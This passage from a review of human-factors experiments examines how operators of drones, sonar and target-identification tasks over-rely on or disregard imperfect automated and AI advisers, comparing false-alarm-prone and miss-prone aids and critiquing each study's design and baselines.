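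In the earlier report, an aid that was 67% reliable at detecting failures gave no gain over working unaided, whichever kind of error it tended to make. A perfectly reliable aid helped with failures but did not improve the search for ground targets. Other groups had an autopilot instead of alerts. Even when it was only 67% reliable and sometimes drifted off course, it improved performance over flying by hand. McCarley and Wickens suggest that automating an action may bring greater and more robust benefits than automating a diagnosis. A plausible reason is that an autopilot reduces the operator's work whenever it functions, whereas the operator still has to check an alert that may be wrong.

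The later report compared an 80% reliable aid, equally prone to misses and false alarms, with two 60% reliable aids like those in the eye-tracking experiment. Its evidence of harm is stronger in one respect, because it compares aided pilots directly with an unaided group. Pilots with either 60% aid took longer to find ground targets than unaided pilots, and about two seconds longer to detect the main targets. Those with the miss-prone aid also called up their instructions again 8.5 times on average, against three times for unaided pilots, perhaps because the extra monitoring made them forget the instructions. Pilots with the 80% aid found more ground targets than the unaided group. The harm fell on the operator's other work, which an evaluation of the alarm alone would not measure.

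As in the eye-tracking experiment, pilots responded more slowly to correct alerts if their aid was false-alarm-prone than if it was miss-prone. A computer model fitted to the data assumed that compliance fell linearly with the aid's false-alarm rate, that reliance on silence rose linearly with its hit rate, and that the two were largely independent. There were already signs in these data that false alarms affected more than the response to alerts, but the measures of the pilots' other tasks were too coarse to settle this. If the model were exactly right, a designer could set the alert threshold knowing that false alarms would weaken only the response to alerts.

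### Are false alarms worse than misses?

The group replaced the drone mission with two laboratory tasks to test properly whether compliance and reliance are independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 undergraduates held a drifting target steady with a joystick while watching a gauge. To read the gauge, they combined two indicators into one number by mental arithmetic and decided whether it had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The range changed in every trial.

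After 20 practice trials, participants completed 80 real trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Each aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%). Participants encountered 32 errors of one kind, whereas the simulator pilots had typically encountered two or three.

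| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Failures not reported, out of 40 | not given | about 2 | about 3 | about 2 |
| Failures reported in safe trials, out of 40 | not given | about 3 | about 12 | about 7 |

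The last two rows follow from the rates at which participants agreed with their aid. This time the comparison with the unaided group is direct. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly slower than unaided participants and significantly worse at telling failures from safe readings. Participants with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure.

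People with faulty aids also did worse on the joystick task than people working alone. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that could be due to chance. The report's text gives 98 for the unaided group and 131 for the perfect aid but describes the perfect aid as better, so those two figures are probably swapped. The unaided group's error is lower than that of either faulty-aid group even if they are.

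Dixon and colleagues describe the damage from false alarms as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people come to doubt the alert. The delays fit this description. Even when the alert was true, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. But most of their errors came from accepting false alarms. They reported 93% of the real failures, a disuse rate of 7%, but accepted 35% of the false alarms, which is their misuse rate. Those acceptances made up about 11 of their roughly 15 errors. The participants doubted the aid enough to respond more slowly, but it still misled them about a gauge that was hard to read.

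The pattern reversed with the miss-prone aid. Participants caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, so misuse was only 5%. About seven in nine of their errors were reports of a failure when the aid was correctly silent. They had good reason to be suspicious, since 32 of the 72 trials in which the aid was silent contained a failure.

Compliance and reliance were independent in only one direction. Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, participants responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as with the perfect aid. But false alarms also reduced reliance on the aid's silence. This was clearest in safe trials when the aid stayed quiet. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. They still tracked significantly worse in those trials than users of the perfect aid, presumably because they were checking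 the gauge. The eye-tracking experiment had hinted at this too.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one, and so many interruptions may be disruptive in themselves. People may also have been glancing at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alert, though that should have made their judgements quicker. Or false alarms may be easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks a false alarm sees at once that the aid was wrong, but may not discover a miss until much later, if ever. Anyone who judges an aid by the errors they notice will then think worse of a false-alarm-prone one and stop trusting it in general.

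False alarms did more harm than misses in this experiment, which compared equal numbers of the two errors, had failures in half of all trials, and gave both tasks equal priority. In real operations, failures are rare and a missed one may lead to the loss of an aircraft, so the result does not justify accepting one more missed engine failure to avoid one false alarm. But false alarms also slow responses to real alerts and take some attention away from everything else, and a designer who counts only the wasted inspection will set the alert threshold too low.

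The low accuracy of these aids also matters. In a task with two equally common answers, an aid that is right 60% of the time is only slightly better than guessing, and unaided participants were right far more often. The simulator's 60% was calculated differently, but Wickens and colleagues accept that it was low, and below the roughly 70% accuracy that such aids need to be useful on average. They argue that the choice was reasonable because aviation alerts often have to predict uncertain events, such as whether two aircraft will come into conflict, and may be no more accurate.

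### When person and aid search in parallel

In another experiment on the drone simulator, an aid that was only 60% reliable improved performance. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), the aid and the operator both looked for the same military targets. This search was very difficult, much more so than reading the gauges in the earlier drone experiments.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the contrast. A pilot who catches 92% of failures alone has little to gain from a poor alert and much to lose. Someone who finds only half of the hidden targets has much more to gain. If an aid finds 60% of the targets, independently of which ones the person finds, together they can find 80%, because the aid misses only 40% of the half that the person misses. (These detection rates are invented for illustration.) The gain shrinks if the person and the aid miss the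 same targets, and disappears if the person stops searching because the aid is there.

The experimenters also varied whether operators were told to prioritize the aided search or their other work. Changing the priority made more difference when the aid was miss-prone. When the aid was prone to false alarms, directing attention to it worsened the combined performance of person and aid. This is a problem for the common-sense remedy of telling operators to pay more attention to their alarms, since operators who obey will spend more time on false alarms and less on their other work. Dixon and colleagues, describing what seems to be an earlier report of the same experiment, say that false alarms disrupted the operators' other task at least as much as misses did.

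### Errors that are equally easy to see

If false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more, the difference should shrink when both are equally noticeable. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 participants, who monitored simulated drones using a collision avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were matched for noticeability. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a set of slides by team member Yamani, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right, and three were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses.

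When visibility was matched, the two kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Trust grew over the session only for the perfect aid. As Meyer's distinction predicts, however, participants complied more with the miss-prone aid's alerts and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid's silence. According to Yamani, trust ratings statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

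Visibility is therefore a good candidate explanation for why false alarms had seemed to put people off an aid altogether. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it had no version with unmatched errors for comparison, and the older studies differ from it in many other ways. The measures also differ, since Jackson and colleagues counted compliance and reliance as rates of agreement with the aid, while the Illinois experiments timed responses and tracked eyes. A false-alarm-prone aid is wrong more often when it sounds, so a lower rate of agreement with its alerts does not necessarily mean disuse.

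A follow-up, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), suggests that distrust can also spread from one machine to another. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Improving the reliable drone would not correct this under-reliance.

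Jackson and colleagues compared their faulty aids with a perfect aid rather than with an unaided group, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone would have avoided more collisions without an aid. Yamani also calls the error rate of about 30% unrealistically high, and describes plans for another experiment to test whether operators remain ready to step in when the system rarely fails.

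## Experiments on long shifts, fatigue and several drones at once

The Illinois pilots flew one drone at a time and had plenty to do, whereas military drone missions are often long and monotonous, and planners want one person to supervise several aircraft. A tired operator might save effort by accepting whatever the aid suggests, which would increase misuse, or might stop paying attention to the aid, which would increase disuse.

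### Two hours with four drones

Researchers at the University of Central Florida, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. They deliberately kept the workload low, with about two things to do per minute. The drones flew themselves and sent back images, and a scripted aid recommended an answer for each image. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they decided whether to authorise a strike on the tanks the aid had marked, which meant telling enemy tanks from friendly ones that differed slightly in size and gun length. The aid was right on 60% of images for 64 of the students and on 86.7% for the other 67. The researchers chose these figures to fall on either side of the estimated break-even point of roughly 70%.

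On the tank task, students with the 60% aid held their accuracy for about 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have prompted a final effort. With the better aid, the decline was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on the diamond task was unsteady in the first hour but held up better in the second. With either aid, students let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes.

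On the tank task, students confirmed the aid's recommendation on a smaller share of images as the session went on, and the share fell most steeply with the 60% aid. The researchers used this share to measure dependence on the aid and had expected it to rise as students tired. Students agreed with the aid more often than its accuracy warranted at the start of the session and less often than it warranted by the end.

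This measure counts agreement with right and wrong advice alike, so it mixes misuse with disuse. But the tank task had only two possible answers, which makes it possible to separate them a little. Call the share of recommendations that a student confirms G. In the notation used earlier:

G = r(1 − D) + (1 − r)M

Adding this to aided accuracy, A, makes the misuse terms cancel out:

A + G = 2r(1 − D) + (1 − r)

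If the aid's reliability stays the same while accuracy and agreement both fall, disuse must have risen. For much of the second hour, students with the 60% aid were less accurate than at the start and also tended to agree with the aid less, so they were probably rejecting more of its right advice. (This assumes that expired images count in neither percentage. The aid's reliability also varied slightly during the session.)

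The researchers suggest that judging the aid's advice is an extra task that people stop doing when they are tired. Experience could also explain the change, because someone who has spent an hour watching an aid get four images in ten wrong has good reason to discount it. The students who felt least engaged did not depend on the aid noticeably more or less than the others, which is some evidence against fatigue as the cause.

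Every student had an aid throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the 60% aid did harm or whether students working alone would have declined just as much.

### A night without sleep

The sonar search experiment by Smith and colleagues kept trained operators awake for about 24 hours. The 36 operators included in the analysis each worked four sessions, starting at 7 am, 6 pm, around half past midnight and 7 am the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the two daytime sessions and with it in the other three.

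| Measure | No aid, daytime | Aid, daytime | Aid, after midnight | Aid, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Misuse | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Disuse | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

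The aid brought no benefit and no clear harm compared with the unaided baseline. Alert operators found about 79% of the main targets with or without it. They took 14 minutes longer on average with the aid, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

Misuse and disuse showed no sign of growing as the operators tired, although the finding is firmer for disuse. The disuse data were about ten times more likely if disuse had stayed the same than if it had changed. The misuse data were about equally likely either way, so a modest change could have occurred. Individual scores are also coarse because each session contained only five main targets, so rejecting a single correct circle raised an operator's disuse by at least 20 percentage points.

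Fatigue did affect operators' confidence. By the last session they were surer of their false alarms, but no surer of their correct detections. In real missions, the navy uses these confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat, so misplaced confidence can have consequences that detection scores don't measure.

Nobody worked without the aid at night, so the experiment had an unaided baseline only for alert operators. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are more likely than the aid to explain why detection stayed steady. In their earlier study, operators working without an aid also kept up their performance through a night awake. Practice may also have contributed to the fall in trust, because by the last session the operators had already used the aid twice.

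Neither this experiment nor the one in Florida supports the idea that tired people accept more bad advice. But the aids in both experiments made mistakes in every session, and the attention model predicts that checking declines most during long runs without failures. A tired operator might therefore behave differently with an aid that almost never fails.

### When the automation stops working

An aid can also fail by shutting down and leaving its work to the operator. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload* (2025) reports an experiment on this with 20 students at Beijing Jiaotong University. The students took the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a standard computer test with several cockpit-like tasks. Each student used a joystick to keep a cross-hair on a target throughout. A script handled the other three tasks, which were correcting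 warning lights and gauges, tuning radios and balancing fuel between tanks.

Each student completed ten six-minute trials. In nine of them, the script failed for one, two or three separate minutes, and the failure affected one, two or three of its tasks. The tenth trial, the control, had no failures.

As failures became more frequent or affected more tasks, tracking got worse, workload rose and trust fell. The researchers also tested situation awareness by blanking the screen without warning and asking participants what it had shown, but found no significant change.

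Some of the effects levelled off:

- **Trust** was lower with one failure than with none, but did not fall significantly further with two or three. It also fell when failures affected two tasks instead of one, but adding the third task made no significant difference.
- **Tracking** was worse with two failures than with one, but not significantly worse again with three.
- **Workload** levelled off once failures affected two tasks, but kept rising with the number of failures.

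These results mostly show how people cope with extra work. When the script failed, students had to do its tasks by hand, so worse tracking is not evidence of misuse or disuse. The control was automation without failures. The researchers did not include a fully manual comparison, although students had practised working by hand for 30 to 45 minutes beforehand. Even in the worst trial, the automation worked half the time, and students might have tracked worse still without it.

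The paper argues that failures raise workload by reducing trust. But students rated their trust and workload at the end of each trial, so it is also possible that a high workload reduced their trust in the automation.

### Does distrust spread between drones?

Someone supervising several drones should ideally judge each one on its own record. A supervisor who doubts all the drones because one is unreliable will underuse the good ones. Researchers call this the "pull-down effect".

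Jackson found this effect in both trust and use in a two-drone experiment at Old Dominion University. Jackson set the drones' reliability at 60% or 90% and varied whether their errors were false alarms or misses. The thesis lists 90% as the higher level of reliability but also describes the better drone as perfectly reliable. If that drone was wrong one time in ten, some of the participants' caution was justified. The experiment had no unaided baseline.

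Experienced fighter pilots did not show the effect in a US Air Force study. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues ran the experiment, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen active and retired pilots supervised four drones from a realistic cockpit simulator. They watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios one drone made errors, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly.

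A faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase the pilots' workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

Expertise may explain why the pilots' results differ from Jackson's, but the Air Force study had no novices to compare them with. The pilots were also told to look for errors in each drone, which may have encouraged them to judge each one separately. With only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest spread of distrust from faulty drones to reliable ones. Lyons told Dolan that it was "just one study, with a pretty small sample size" and called for replication. Putting students and pilots through the same scenarios would be a better test of expertise. The Air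 Force study compared faulty drones with reliable ones and had no baseline of pilots working unaided.

### Advice that changes during a mission

Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied what happens when the quality of advice changes partway through a mission in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four combat drones against enemy air defences. In each mission, they decided whether each of five possible targets was real or a decoy.

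A tablet showed a confidence score for each potential target, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The scores were supposedly based on the drones' combined sensor data, but an experimenter controlled whether they were right. Participants could check a score by opening the data from individual drones, and they learned the correct answer after each decision.

Participants followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in missions where the advice was good throughout or good at first than in missions where it was bad throughout or bad at first. Their average trust rating was also higher, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 2.37. Following fewer recommendations in the missions with worse advice was partly the right response, since more of the recommendations were wrong.

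Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed later. This is plausible, but the mission that began well had three right recommendations and the one that began badly had two, so they differed in overall accuracy as well as in order. However, trust did not differ significantly between missions with three and five right recommendations, or between those with none and two, and the number of right recommendations alone would not predict that pattern.

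The paper is also inconsistent about the order of the third and fourth missions. According to the text, the advice went from good to bad in the third mission and was bad throughout the fourth, but the design table lists them the other way round. The text is probably correct, because otherwise participants would have reported high trust in a mission where all the advice was wrong.

Participants had confidence scores in every mission, so this study had no unaided baseline either. They identified fewer targets correctly when the advice was bad, but the study can't show whether they would have done better with no advice.

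### A partial baseline

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, the four-drone experiment described near the beginning, comes closer to comparing aided with unaided work. Its 41 participants each completed four five-minute missions with different amounts of help from scripted agents. In the "manual" mission, the agents found possible targets but didn't help classify them. In the "advice" mission, the agents also suggested a label. In the "consent" mission, the agents filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" mission, the agents also confirmed the label, and the participant could change it afterward. The labels were about 92% reliable.

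| Mission | Targets correctly identified | Participants who chose an unsafe convoy route |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 2 of 41 |

Participants identified significantly more targets correctly in the consent and veto missions than in the manual one, and reported less workload and stress. Advice alone made no significant difference, perhaps because participants still had to enter every label themselves. As the agents took over more of the work, participants left more of the agents' labelling mistakes uncorrected. So over-reliance increased, but the agents were right often enough that performance still improved. Too few participants chose unsafe routes to show which kind of help was best for choosing a route.

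In the manual mission, participants classified targets without help, but the agents still found targets for them, as in the other three missions. Because every mission had automated detection, comparing them can't show whether it made participants search less carefully themselves.

Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the missions, but they took more pictures of their own in the advice and consent missions, which the researchers interpreted as distrust. Taking extra pictures could equally have been good supervision, since the agents missed two targets in every mission and participants could find those targets only by looking for themselves. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme trust ratings or picture counts, so the results may leave out some of the most and least trusting participants.

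### Stated trust and actual use

A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), directly tested whether people who say they trust automation use it more. Seventeen military aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, did a version of the Beijing students' cockpit-like tasks in four trials of about five minutes each. Automation was available for all four tasks, and the aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The researchers set the automation's reliability at 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two.

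Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used. Those with higher general trust tended to give higher ratings. But neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted a prompt.

The kind of task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators switched on the automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for managing fuel and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the aircraft's systems. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, although five minutes may be too short to notice the difference.

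With only 17 people, the study can't rule out a link between trust and use. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Keeping the automation on for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with lower reported workload. The aviators chose when to use the automation, so other differences between the periods with and without it may explain some of the gain. Automation was available in every trial, so there was no unaided baseline.

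Scielzo and Lin found that trust ratings given after a mission correlated with following recommendations (0.48) and with identifying targets correctly (0.41). But these figures combine several missions from each person, some with good advice and some with bad. Good advice could have raised both trust and the number of recommendations people followed, even if more trusting people were no more likely to follow a given recommendation. Ratings given during missions did not correlate significantly with either measure.

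A drone study that measures only trust therefore can't establish whether operators over-rely or under-rely on an aid. A questionnaire alone could have wrongly suggested that disuse was growing among the sonar operators. Similarly, trust levelled off in the Beijing experiment, but that doesn't show that students' willingness to use the automation did too.

The evidence on whether distrust spreads has the same problem. The fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones stayed stable, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that they would choose those drones as often as they should. Jackson provides more direct evidence of under-reliance, because participants also used the better drone less.

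## Target identification experiments with AI advice

Most of the experiments with several drones had no unaided baseline, but many experiments on identifying targets have one. Each participant first decides alone whether a target is friendly or hostile, then hears advice and answers again. The first answers serve as the baseline, and the researcher can see which of them the advice changed.

Asking people the same question twice may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. This design also can't measure omission errors, because everyone has already answered when the advice arrives.

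### Random advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented the task as 12 drone missions. In each mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After receiving a robot's assessment, they answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

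The robot said that it could make mistakes, but it did not analyse the images. It followed a script that made it agree with the participant's first answer in half the missions and disagree in the other half, whichever answer was correct, so its advice was no more accurate than chance.

| Measure | Students in the laboratory (135) | Adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
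| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Expected if people reversed right and wrong answers equally often | 46.3% | 44.8% |

The last row is a calculation from the published averages. If the students had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, they would have kept 41.7% of their right answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones:

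0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463

Participants actually scored 53.8%, so they could still partly tell good advice from bad. If their first answers were as accurate in the missions where the robot disagreed as they were overall, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones in those missions.

According to Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, the online participants were also more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. But their final accuracy was 41.3%, lower than if they had reversed answers indiscriminately, which suggests the opposite. The published averages don't explain the mismatch, so only the first experiment gives clear evidence that participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers.

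Holbrook and colleagues describe the harm as a loss of roughly 20% in accuracy, but this applies only to the half of missions in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, students kept nearly all their answers and their accuracy barely changed. Over the whole session, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

The harm also depends on the robot being right only half the time. If the robot's errors had been unrelated to the students' own, and the students had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, a robot that was right 90% of the time would have raised their accuracy to about 86%. One that was right about 66% of the time would have left it unchanged.

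Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was wrong, and without feedback they had little chance to correct it.

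Making the robot more humanlike had little effect on how often people reversed their answers. Students did so about as often whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. Online, participants reversed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a machine disagreed in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted the task to make participants feel that a mistake would be grave, not to model how armed forces classify images or identify targets. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to a confident-sounding adviser when they can't check a fading memory, but don't show how often a trained analyst would accept a wrong identification.

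### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden.

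After their first answer, most participants received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Neither adviser was real, and the experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not answer again, so these rounds don't measure how often people would have changed their answers without advice.

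Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. They did so more often in harder rounds or when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Participants who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed over 25%.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in the effect of knowing about AI. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

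But these percentages do not measure over-reliance, because a changed answer can be a correction as well as a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by following advice that is right half the time. Participants with low practice scores provide better evidence. When they changed their answers to follow the AI's advice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing which advice to follow.

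### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice, from the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
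| Answers changed after advice, from the main comparison | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice are consistent but use different denominators. The lower figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher figures are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, which makes them roughly twice as large. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

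The two sets of overall rates of changing answers also differ by a factor of about two, but Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The lower rates may be the number of changes in only some rounds, such as those with wrong advice, divided by the total number of rounds. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians.

The last row of the table can't be treated as a disuse rate, and it can't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance was the bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues call these cases "algorithm aversion", meaning a reluctance to follow an algorithm, and conclude that it was much more common than following wrong advice. But the cadets' 44.4% is 229 out of 516 rounds, and the advice was correct in only about 258 of the 516. If all 229 were rejections, cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count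 includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the cadet had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including teaching about AI, may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. But the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the result has several other possible explanations.

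One possible explanation for the gap between the cadets and the civilians is that the cadets were better at the task. The gap remains after Kahn and colleagues' model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill. The civilians' practice score of 52% is also strikingly low for clear images with no time limit. Some may have misunderstood the task or made little effort, and people who answer carelessly may also change their answers carelessly.

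Greater skill would also have given the cadets more chances to be misled. Only a person whose first answer is right can switch to wrong advice, because a person whose first answer is wrong already agrees with it. This makes the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice more impressive than it first appears, but it doesn't show that training caused the low rate.

Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI tools had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI, but they accept that greater exposure to AI since 2022 explains some of the difference in AI background between the groups. People who have seen a chatbot make mistakes may be more cautious whether or not they have had military training. Repeating the survey with new civilians would help test this.

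In the model, AI background made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice, which suggests that teaching about AI was not what made the cadets harder to mislead. Training in making decisions under pressure or the academy's selection of applicants could still have helped. Testing cadets before and after a course, alongside others who have not yet taken it, would separate the effects of training from those of selection.

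### When military personnel disregard the aid

Australian researchers found no detectable effect of AI-style labels on trainee officers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They had to decide whether to shoot a person who came into view, and their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

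The researchers added boxes and labels to some clips by hand or script, imitating the output of image-recognition software and including deliberate errors. Because the labels appeared during the clip, trainees did not give a separate answer before seeing them. Other clips had no labels and provided the unaided baseline.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. The object carried by the person in the clip had a much larger effect. In one set of clips, trainees were far more likely to decide wrongly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. The mistake in the camera clips was shooting someone who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, so the result suggests that trainees under-relied on them.

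The results do not rule out an effect of labels. Even the most precise estimate is compatible with correct labels lowering a trainee's chance of deciding correctly from 50% to 40% or raising it to 60%, and a change that large would matter in combat.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to following the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced this aversion.

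An officer can be right to reject a recommendation to strike. The officer may agree with the aid about who the target is but decide that the strike would probably kill too many civilians. This would be disuse only if the recommendation was right about both the target's identity and whether the likely civilian deaths were acceptable. Rejecting correct information can also be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues cite the airliner that the crew of USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 as an example.

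### Advice on a moral choice

Military trainees can also be easy to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. They first chose alone. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

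After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was almost the same for the robot (49%) and the human adviser (48%). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

There was no correct answer, so these changes can't count as misuse or disuse. All the cadets received the recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their minds because the repeated questions made them think again. Many already leaned toward protecting civilians, which may explain why the second recommendation was so effective. In their written explanations, cadets mostly gave moral reasons, and few said they were simply following the adviser.

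### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how researchers counted reversals. The 58% rate among Holbrook's students covers only missions in which the robot disagreed with them, while Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers every round with advice, even when the advice matched the first answer. Across all missions, Holbrook's students changed about 30% of their answers and the online participants about 35%. These figures are still higher than the 23% among the public and 14% among the cadets, but the gap is much smaller.

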